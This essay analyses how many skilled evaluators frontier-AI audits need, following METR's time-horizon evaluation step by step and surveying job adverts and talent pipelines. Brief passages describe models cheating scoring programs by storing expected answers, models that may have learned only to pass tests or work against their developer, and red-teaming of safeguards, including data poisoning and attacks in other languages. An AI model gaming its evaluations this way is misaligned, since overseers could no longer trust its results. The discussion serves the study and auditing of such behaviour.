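At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own evaluations to check that it ran them as described. They also attack the model, examine the records behind decisions to release it, and interview staff to check whether the company follows its policies. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Few organisations have experts in all of these, so a lead auditor would hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

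Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 3 very difficult at best with the methods of January 2026, and level 4 infeasible. Charnock and colleagues are already asking for continuous assessment, one feature of the higher levels, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Independence rules reduce the number of people who can audit AI companies. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between developers and auditors should wait before working on their former employer's case. They admit that strict rules could leave too few auditors, since many experts hold shares in AI companies.

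Auditing firms also face difficulty staying independent of their clients. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each.

### A staffing estimate

The number of full-time people that a set of audits needs is:

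people = developers × assignments per year × team size × weeks per assignment / working weeks per year

The following estimate uses these assumptions:

- **Six developers.** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the heads of Microsoft and xAI have expressed support for embedded assessments.
- **Four assignments a year at each developer.** This matches the Massachusetts proposal, with one compliance audit and three risk evaluations.
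- **Eight people per team.** METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six each, but an audit of catastrophic risks would have to cover more subjects than Apollo's does.
- **Eight weeks per assignment.** This is slightly longer than Transluce's pilot and about half as long as Apollo's.
- **46 working weeks a year**, all of them spent on assignments.

Together, these make 6 × 4 × 8 × 8 = 1,536 person-weeks, or about 33 full-time people. That is nearly as many as METR's whole staff of 35, and a third more than its 25 technical staff. Each additional developer would require between five and six more people.

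Team size and duration are the least certain assumptions. The table keeps the other three fixed and gives the number of full-time people needed.

| Team size | 4 weeks per assignment | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 8 | 17 | 33 |
| 8 people | 17 | 33 | 67 |
| 12 people | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Short assignments by teams of four would need the equivalent of a quarter of METR's staff. Assignments of 16 weeks, close to Apollo's four months, would need almost twice METR's staff with teams of eight and almost three times with teams of 12. Four 16-week assignments would not fit into one year without overlapping, so each developer would sometimes have two teams at once.

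Audit costs provide a rough check on the base case. If a full-time evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, an assignment of 64 person-weeks (eight people for eight weeks) costs about $700,000, which falls between AVERI's estimates for levels 1 and 2. Apollo's six people for four months would cost about $1.1 million at the same rate, which is in the range for level 2. So a team of eight working for eight weeks is probably too small for a level 2 audit, and the base-case figure of 33 is more likely to be too low than too high if the law requires in-depth audits.

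Evaluators also need time away from assignments to build new tasks, improve their methods and train newcomers. If these duties took 40% of their time, the base case would require 56 people instead of 33.

Continuous assessment would take a similar number of people or more. A permanent team of six at each of the six developers would take 36 people. If each developer needed a separate team of six for each of AVERI's four kinds of risk, the total would be 144, which is within the 110 to 200 estimated above for everyone who evaluates models outside the companies.

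Irwin concludes that too few people have the right skills for a regime as strong as the one in Massachusetts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

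The estimate is closer to Purser's view for a modest version of the Massachusetts scheme. The 33 people needed equal between a sixth and a third of today's outside evaluators, so a determined effort could assemble them. But nearly all of today's evaluators already have other work, including work under the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Unless the new audits replaced some of that work, employers would have to find or train most of the 33. Irwin's conclusion is right for permanent teams covering every major risk.

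Jacobs and Beyer propose phasing the system in. Jacobs told Irwin that their bill would have the government do some of the work until a "real IVO ecosystem" existed (IVOs are independent verification organisations). Companies would then not have to hire auditors before those auditors existed, and several small organisations would not each have to build the same tests.

But the government would need evaluators too. At the $500,000 per person a year assumed above, the US centre's whole budget would pay for only 20 people, fewer than the base case requires. Britain's much larger institute suggests that a government can build such a team if it funds one. In the short term, though, the government would recruit partly from the same non-profits and companies. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

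### Could accountants and lawyers do the audits?

The estimate assumes that every team member is a specialist evaluator, but much of an audit does not require one. Brundage and colleagues expect law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security to do some of the work, either leading audits or as subcontractors. Anthropic's use of Accenture suggests that large professional firms are already interested.

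The Illinois audit suits them particularly well. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as an outside check on a company's compliance programme, and Irwin calls it fairly light because it measures companies against their own promises. If a developer has promised to test every model for hacking ability before release, an accountant can check that the test took place in time and that the published result matches the record. A lawyer can check whether the company reported the incidents the law covers, and a security assessor can try to break into the system storing the model.

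If each of the six developers had one such audit a year, and each audit took six people eight weeks, the total would be 288 person-weeks, or about six full-time people. If only two members of each team had to be evaluators, the audits would need about two full-time evaluators. Massachusetts would need about 27 for the same compliance audits plus three risk evaluations a year by specialist teams of eight. The risk evaluations alone would take 25 of them, as many people as METR has on its technical staff.

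Mixed teams could further reduce the number of evaluators needed. If lawyers, accountants and security assessors filled half the places on every team in the base case, the number would fall from 33 to about 17. Brundage and colleagues also suggest extra training for academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills, and an accreditation system that would let people without full credentials take on limited tasks under supervision.

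But a company can pass a compliance audit with a bad test. In the hacking example, poor elicitation might have hidden some of the model's ability. The test took place on time, the records are accurate, and the company has kept its promise, so an auditor who does not know how to elicit a model's full ability would have no reason to object. Testing the model without the software around it can also understate its ability. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reported.

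A detailed official checklist would help with known mistakes like these, but it would be harder to write one for the possibility that a model is working against its developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Good results on the existing tests may only mean that training has taught the model to pass them. An accountant could verify that the company reported those results correctly, but deciding whether they are evidence of safety would take an experienced evaluator.

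## What does an evaluator do, and which skills does each step need?

This section describes an experienced evaluator's skills by following one evaluation from start to finish: METR's best-known one, which measures a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months across 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

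The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

An evaluation starts with a possible harm. Kwa and colleagues mention AI systems that could autonomously develop biological or nuclear weapons, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Testing for either ability directly would be reckless, but both would require a model to complete many steps without help. METR therefore measures whether models can complete long tasks in software and research.

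Threat modelling means working back from a harm to the abilities a model would need to cause it. An evaluator who does this badly can precisely measure something that has little bearing on the danger. For example, a written virology exam might be a poor test of whether a model could help someone whose obstacle is laboratory technique.

The first version of the evaluation had 170 tasks. In one that takes people three seconds, the model picks which of four file names belongs to a particular kind of program. In one that takes people 56 minutes, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. In one that takes people eight hours, it has to speed up software for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30. Each task comes with instructions, any files needed, and a program that scores the result.

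Task writers need to be good programmers who know the subject and can spot loopholes. Confusing instructions can make a model look weaker than it is, and a loophole in the scoring can make it look stronger. METR had people complete every task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Even so, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 15 of the 170 tasks behind a widely cited result were later removed and 40 others had their definitions changed, almost a third in total. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat.

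### Timing people

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR recorded participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed.

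A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would make the tasks look about 25% longer. Models' measured time horizons would then be longer even though the models had not improved.

This step requires experimental design, including deciding whose time to measure. When METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A job that takes a maintainer one hour could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 5 to 18 hours. An evaluator who reported newcomers' times as experts' times would make a model look far more capable than it is.

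Skilled people also differ in how long they take on the same task. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average, even though a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Errors in the human times therefore seem to matter much more for estimates of a single model's ability than for the trend.

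Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks requires a lot of work. According to a comment under the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete set of human times for METR's two main groups of tasks took several researcher-years to collect. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 had estimated times.

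In the largest group of tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable times, a success rate of 62%. At that rate, getting three usable times for each of the 26 tasks would take about 126 attempts. If each attempt lasted at least eight hours, that would be more than 1,000 hours of skilled work, not counting the time staff spend recruiting participants and reviewing recordings.

### Getting the model to do its best

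A model needs software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and passes the results of each action back to it. The evaluator first works out how the new model behaves and tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. METR uses the main tasks only after this step. Keeping the two sets apart prevents the evaluator from adjusting the scaffold to suit the main tasks.

When METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran the same tasks on the old and new software. Of the five models compared, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was nine minutes with the old software and six with the new. Both set-ups were reasonable and professionally built, so a careless one could understate a model's ability by more. Elicitation therefore takes engineering skill and familiarity with how particular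 models go wrong.

METR then runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and some tasks need repairs. An engineer who can find faults in unfamiliar systems is valuable here, since a broken server can be mistaken for a failure by the model.

### Checking for cheating and broken tasks

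A model can get a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might store the expected answers instead of calculating them, and the scoring program might accept this. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag such cases, and staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. They also check whether any runs failed because they reached a limit that the evaluator set.

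Checking transcripts takes patience and close reading. Someone who checks only the total scores will miss cheating that has raised them. In its job advert for people to run evaluations, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for recruits who "can spot bugs in transcripts".

### Fitting the curve

The next step turns a long list of passes and failures into one number. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

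success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 0.7, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success.

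| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A program searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, so that nine variations on a puzzle do not count as nine pieces of evidence. In practice the slope is slightly shallower than in the table; METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average at about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 48 minutes, one-fifth of its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found the same ratio in their data.

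The evaluator needs to know enough statistics to notice when the program is wrong. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty for steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. The program had run without any error message, so ordinary software testing might not have revealed the problem.

A correct program can also give strange results. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula treats such failures as almost impossible for so capable a model. The program can fit them only with a shallower curve. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the curve became steeper and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

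A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out a similar oddity in the first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the curve down. The post criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 tasks in the range that mattered. This criticism is fair for comparisons between two similar models but weaker against the long-term trend, because the horizons in the first study ranged from a few seconds to about an hour.

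### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 independent tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. If another model passes 65, the evaluator can't yet tell which is better.

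The evaluator needs many more tasks to distinguish 60% from 65%. With *n* tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.35) / *n*). A gap of five points equals 1.96 of these standard errors when *n* is about 720. But if the true rates are 60% and 65%, the measured gap will still fall short of that threshold about half the time. The evaluator would need about 1,470 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and METR's version 1.1 has 228.

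Running the same tasks again is a poor substitute for adding new ones. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, running 100 such tasks six times each provides only about as much information as running 138 tasks once. An evaluator who treated the 600 runs as independent would report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

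Giving both models the same tasks helps more, because some of the luck in choosing tasks then cancels out. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, about 360 tasks would be enough instead of 720. An evaluator who knows this could avoid building hundreds of tasks.

Very high reliability is harder to measure. A model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. METR gives a similar figure of about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to contain errors, because if mistakes made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%.

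The choice of tasks can matter more than any of these calculations. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so models may have trained on them. Without those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the horizon fell because the model is good at optimisation problems, which several of the public tasks involve. An evaluator has to investigate such a result before deciding whether it shows cheating, a real strength or chance.

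### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name describes. METR measures "time horizon" mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, although the name suggests a limit on the length of any job a model can do. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

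The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that could run out. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each point lowered models' success rates by about eight percentage points. If that pattern continued beyond the tasks METR tested, a model's success rate would be about 47 percentage points lower on a research paper at the bottom of that range than on the average task. But models improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. The measure is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of which jobs they can already do.

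High benchmark scores do not guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons estimated from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Part of the gap could come from his method, because he converted scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons and compared them with figures the companies measured in their own ways. But a gap that large would be difficult to explain by conversion errors alone. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the design of METR's benchmark is not good enough for such an influential measure.

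An evaluator can respond by testing the question more directly. To measure how much researchers gain from a better model, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment matters because the best researchers might all have picked the newer model if given the choice. But everyone worked on the same task, so the speed-up might be quite different on another.

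METR has also changed its main measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated measure includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation, and METR's researchers scored these themselves. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but they take more of the evaluators' time.

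### Writing up the result

The last step is to explain what the evidence supports, which takes judgement. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5, for example, could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, concentrate on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An evaluator writing up such results has to give readers some idea of where the limit might be, which the scores alone don't show, without sounding more certain than the tests allow.

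A good write-up also includes warnings about the numbers readers are most likely to misuse. METR warns on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. A journalist or regulator looking at the graph probably doesn't know, as someone who has run the evaluation does, that few tasks are that long and that most of their times are estimates.

### Work that needs other specialists

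Other evaluations need different knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team, for example, attacks the safeguards meant to stop models from helping criminals. Its work includes building software that finds attacks automatically and studying how attackers could plant hidden weaknesses in a model's training data (UK AISI, *Misuse Red Team*). A tester who knows only published attacks may wrongly conclude that a safeguard is sound because it blocks all of them.

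METR also wants people to investigate incidents. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes placing researchers inside frontier developers to do this and to test the systems that monitor AI agents. An investigator has to work out from incomplete records what an agent did and whether anyone could have noticed sooner. Digital forensics experts already do similar work, but here the evidence may include the model's written reasoning.

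In biology and chemistry, the hard part is often judging whether an answer would work. A model can describe a laboratory procedure fluently but leave out the step that makes it succeed. A programmer can count how many questions the model answered, but a biologist with laboratory experience has to decide whether the answers would help anyone. One person doesn't need both skills. In a 2025 advert for engineers to evaluate catastrophic risks, Anthropic required neither previous AI research nor expertise in a particular risk.

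Audits depend more on documents and conversations. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access to the model. The assessors had to decide which of the 212 scores mattered and identify what the company had not been asked. An interviewer who knows little about how models are trained may accept an incomplete answer because it sounds technical.

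Auditors must also tell readers how much their conclusions rest on secret evidence. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers need such a table to judge how much they are taking on trust, and writing one without revealing the secrets takes some skill.

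Evaluation also needs specialists in language and culture. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that was rarer in its safety training. Machine translation helps testers find obvious cases, but it can miss slang, euphemisms and insults that depend on local history. A fluent speaker can judge whether a reply is harmful and write requests that local people would make. Few evaluators will know more than a handful of languages well, so testing in many languages requires many part-time specialists.

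### What employers ask for

Recent job adverts list few formal requirements. The table compares adverts from two non-profits, a government institute and a frontier developer. The METR and British adverts specify no minimum degree or years of experience.

| Employer and role | Date | Main skills sought | Degree | Years of experience | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, evaluation execution | Online in August 2026 | Software engineering, speed, attention to detail | None stated | None stated | $286,000–$503,000 |
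| METR, research | March 2026 | Research design and execution, software engineering | None stated | None stated | $286,000–$503,000 |
| UK AISI, misuse red team | Closed 30 September 2026 | Research on language models, publications, research code | None stated | None stated | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Apollo Research, evaluations engineer | November 2025 | Python, data analysis, communication | None required | None required | £100,000–£200,000 for its research roles |
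| Anthropic, model evaluations | April 2026 | Python, communication | Bachelor's degree or equivalent | Depends on job level | $320,000–$485,000 |

The Apollo entry combines two adverts from Apollo Research. *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) describes a job running tests of unreleased models and automating the process. The company welcomed self-taught candidates for this job. The pay range of roughly $135,000 to $270,000 comes from *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. Anthropic's figures are from *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* (2026).

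METR's lowest advertised salary is higher than Apollo's highest. At the same exchange rate, the top British government salary is worth about $196,000. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, which would add only about $29,000 at that level. London and Berkeley differ in taxes and living costs, so the gap in living standards is smaller than the gap in pay. Still, an evaluator in London could earn considerably more by moving, without needing any new skills.

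These jobs have no degree requirements, but they are still not easy to get. The British institute looks for peer-reviewed publications in leading machine-learning conferences or journals, although its list gives examples of expertise and applicants do not need every item. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a related team that hires from junior to principal level, requires at least one substantial completed research project in AI safety, security or alignment. Some jobs also require security vetting, which excludes some foreign experts because the more common kinds usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, according to the AI Security Institute.

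Employers mostly rely on their own tests of ability. These tests matter because a computer science degree is poor evidence that someone will notice a broken task. METR's *Careers* page lists a coding test, take-home work, interviews and an office trial of about two days, though not every candidate does all of these. Apollo's process for evaluations engineers included a take-home test, three technical interviews and a conversation with the chief executive.

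For its role running evaluations, METR requires engineering skill and treats research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, as a bonus. For its research role, it wants people who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations" and can make progress on poorly defined questions. A strong programmer could therefore qualify for the first role well before the second, though both have the same salary range.

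AI is already changing the engineering part of the work. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Takeoff Intel*, online in September 2026, includes reviewing and supervising AI-written code among the duties of an engineer who builds evaluations. Writing code by hand is becoming less important in such a job, but the engineer still has to recognise code that runs without errors but measures the wrong thing.

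### Which skills carry over from other careers?

A software engineer already has many of the skills needed to build scaffolds, run thousands of tests and find out why a server has failed. Treating the output as evidence is unfamiliar, because engineers usually want a program to pass its tests, whereas an evaluator has to ask whether a pass is good evidence of the model's ability. Engineers may also need to learn how to design experiments and estimate uncertainty. They can learn the 720-task calculation in an afternoon, but need more practice to recognise that 600 runs are not 600 independent tasks.

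Scientists often start with the opposite strengths. A psychologist may know a lot about construct validity and how to time people fairly, and a physicist may be quick to spot a badly fitted curve. Both have experience reporting the limitations of their results. Many scientists would need to improve their programming before they could run a large evaluation alone, and those used to spending two years on a paper would have to learn to produce a useful answer in two weeks.

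Auditors know how to sample records, interview staff and keep a trail of evidence that somebody else can check. They are also used to clients who would prefer a favourable report. But they usually lack the technical knowledge to recognise weak elicitation. They can learn the vocabulary from a course, but recognising weak elicitation probably requires some experience of eliciting capabilities from models.

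All three would have to learn how models behave, and much of that comes from watching them. In a recruitment post, Apollo Research described running tests every couple of weeks on models from the major companies, and told applicants they would develop an intuition for models' behaviour "that almost no one else has". A newcomer can practise at home with public models, the free Inspect software and the 34 public tasks among METR's 228. The other 194 tasks, unreleased models and companies' internal records are available almost only to people who already have the job.

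## Why do so few people have the experience?

Evaluators learn much of their work by doing it, and few people have had the chance. Generative models have been widely used for about four years, and outsiders rarely see the most capable ones before release. The companies that train these models also compete for the people who understand them. Rules about residence and conflicts of interest exclude some of the remaining candidates.

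### Four years of practice at most

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, treats that release as the start of generative AI as a mass-market product. By that measure, nobody has much more than four years' experience of testing widely used generative models. Some researchers had worked with earlier language models such as GPT-3, released in 2020, but far fewer people used those.

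Growth makes long experience rarer still. Suppose a field grows at a rate *g* each year, newcomers arrive with no experience, and nobody leaves. If the field had *N* people *T* years ago, it has *N*(1 + *g*)^*T* today, and only the original *N* have been there for at least *T* years. Hence:

share with at least *T* years' experience = (1 + *g*)^−*T*

| Growth per year | At least 2 years | At least 3 years | At least 5 years |
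|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 68% | 56% | 39% |
| 50% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 100% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

The number of technical AI safety staff grew by 21% a year, according to the 2025 count of AI safety workers, while 80,000 Hours' figures imply that the whole field has grown by slightly more than 50% a year since 2017. Evaluation may have grown faster than the rest of AI safety, since METR was founded only in 2022 and the British institute in 2023.

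Real fields also lose people. In a field that grows 21% a year, 39% of the staff have at least five years' experience if nobody leaves, but 23% do if a tenth of the staff leave each year, regardless of experience. Some newcomers, though, bring relevant experience from elsewhere, such as a psychologist who has spent ten years designing tests of human ability.

The formula gives experienced people as a share of the field, and growth does not reduce their number. A field that had 100 people five years ago has at most 100 people with five years' experience, whether it now employs 260 or 3,200. Higher pay can increase that number only by bringing back people who have left. In the field of 3,200, there would be 31 people with less experience for each of the 100, which is one reason mentors are scarce.

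How much this matters depends on how many years of experience an evaluator needs, and some of what evaluators know goes out of date quickly. METR published its time-horizon method only in 2025. In an advert online in August 2026, METR called the measure "close to saturation", meaning that the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. It expected to run a replacement on models over the following 6 to 18 months, and had also begun to measure what models tend to do and how easily people can monitor them. Someone who spent 2023 writing exam questions for chatbots would have had to learn to test agents on long tasks, and might now have to learn to test the systems that monitor those agents.

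Other knowledge stays useful when the models change. An evaluator who has seen one model exploit a badly written scoring program will look for the same fault when evaluating the next. But five years' experience is probably not five times as useful as one year's, and some employers seem to agree. METR's and the British institute's adverts state no minimum number of years. *Platform Engineer Intern*, METR's 2026 advert for a job building the software behind its work, says that evidence of learning quickly matters more than experience with every item on the list.

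The field's youth explains the shortage of senior evaluators better than it explains the shortage of evaluators in general. If a field grows by 50% a year, only 13% of its staff have at least five years' experience, but 44% have at least two. If two years is enough for most of the work, a field can grow quickly and still have many competent people, provided newcomers spend those two years doing the right things.

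### Work that outsiders cannot practise

Newcomers outside the companies often can't do the work that would give them this experience. Brundage and colleagues found that, in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model requests and read its replies, as an ordinary user can. A select few could test models early or see more, such as a model's written reasoning. Very few could examine or alter a model's internal workings.

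A person with black-box access can learn to write tasks, build scaffolds and analyse results. But customers normally see a finished model with its safeguards on. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester can't easily tell whether it is incapable of doing so or its safeguards blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues argue that testers need versions without safeguards to find the upper limit of a system's risk. A customer also can't watch a model's behaviour change during training, or check whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

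Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are a partial substitute for access to a frontier developer. Anyone with enough computing power can download one, remove its safeguards and study its internals. This is good practice for much of the technical work, but it gives no experience with a frontier developer's records, staff or monitoring systems.

Even a job at an evaluation organisation does not guarantee full access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Under the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. METR shares its own methods, tasks and software more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of this work. Apollo Research also shares information with as few people as practical and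 starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

These precautions are sensible, since a company would not show an unreleased model to an evaluator that leaked information. But they slow the spread of experience, because a new employee can't learn from a colleague's investigation by hearing about it over lunch.

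Computing costs are another obstacle. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text that companies charge for). A university group without free tokens has to pay for every test. METR's standard evaluation takes roughly 1,000 runs. At a hypothetical $20 a run, testing one model would cost $20,000 and comparing ten would cost $200,000, excluding staff.

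Access improved in 2026. For its pilot in February and March, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' raw reasoning. METR has since placed six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Including the smaller teams and the government institutes, probably several dozen outsiders have access well beyond a customer's. Most were already experienced evaluators, so the new agreements do little for beginners until those teams take on junior members.

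The main obstacle to outside evaluation seems to have changed. Around 2024, METR thought companies' reluctance to share access and information limited such evaluation more than its own lack of capacity did. By August 2026, Barnes considered the shortage of people the main limit. 金融界 reports that by then governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help understanding and testing AI. The two views are compatible. While companies shared little, few outsiders could learn the work, so few were ready to do it when companies began to share more.

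Lack of access also explains why most of the experience is inside the companies. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can study unreleased models every week, while a capable academic may never see one. If time were the only problem, people outside the companies would have gained experience about as fast as people inside them.

### Competing with the companies

The companies also have the money to keep the people they train. METR's base salaries for researchers are close to Anthropic's for model evaluations. METR's range of $286,000 to $503,000 starts about 11% lower and ends about 4% higher. If the jobs are comparable, METR has had to raise both ends of its range by roughly 80% since about late 2023, when it advertised $158,000 to $276,000.

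The remaining gap is mostly in shares, which METR can't offer. Suppose a company offers a researcher a salary of $450,000 and shares worth $300,000 a year. If METR matches the salary, the researcher still gives up 40% of the total by choosing METR. The value of the shares depends on the company's success, so the real difference could be much larger or smaller.

Governments pay less. METR pays its interns $150 an hour, which would come to about $312,000 over a full year of 40-hour weeks, while the top of the British institute's range for red-teamers is about $196,000. Yet the institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, so many good people must value something other than pay, such as early access to models or the chance to influence policy. Universities usually pay postdoctoral researchers less than any of these employers pays evaluators.

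AI companies have hired much of the most experienced talent. A METR employee once listed from memory about 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or in safety research at universities and non-profits. That is more people than METR's entire technical staff. The same employee counted only two or three people at METR who had worked full-time in technical AI safety before joining. One critic counted more, and METR had deliberately avoided hiring people away from other useful safety work.

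New AI PhDs are less concentrated in industry than they were in 2022. According to Stanford HAI, their number in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a commentary on HAI's index, reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022, and 31.59% went to academia.

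The share of new PhDs going to industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 62.75% in 2024. There were 122 new PhDs in 2024 for every 100 in 2022, so these percentages imply that the number going to industry stayed about the same. Stanford HAI's summary describes the share, rather than the number, as flat.

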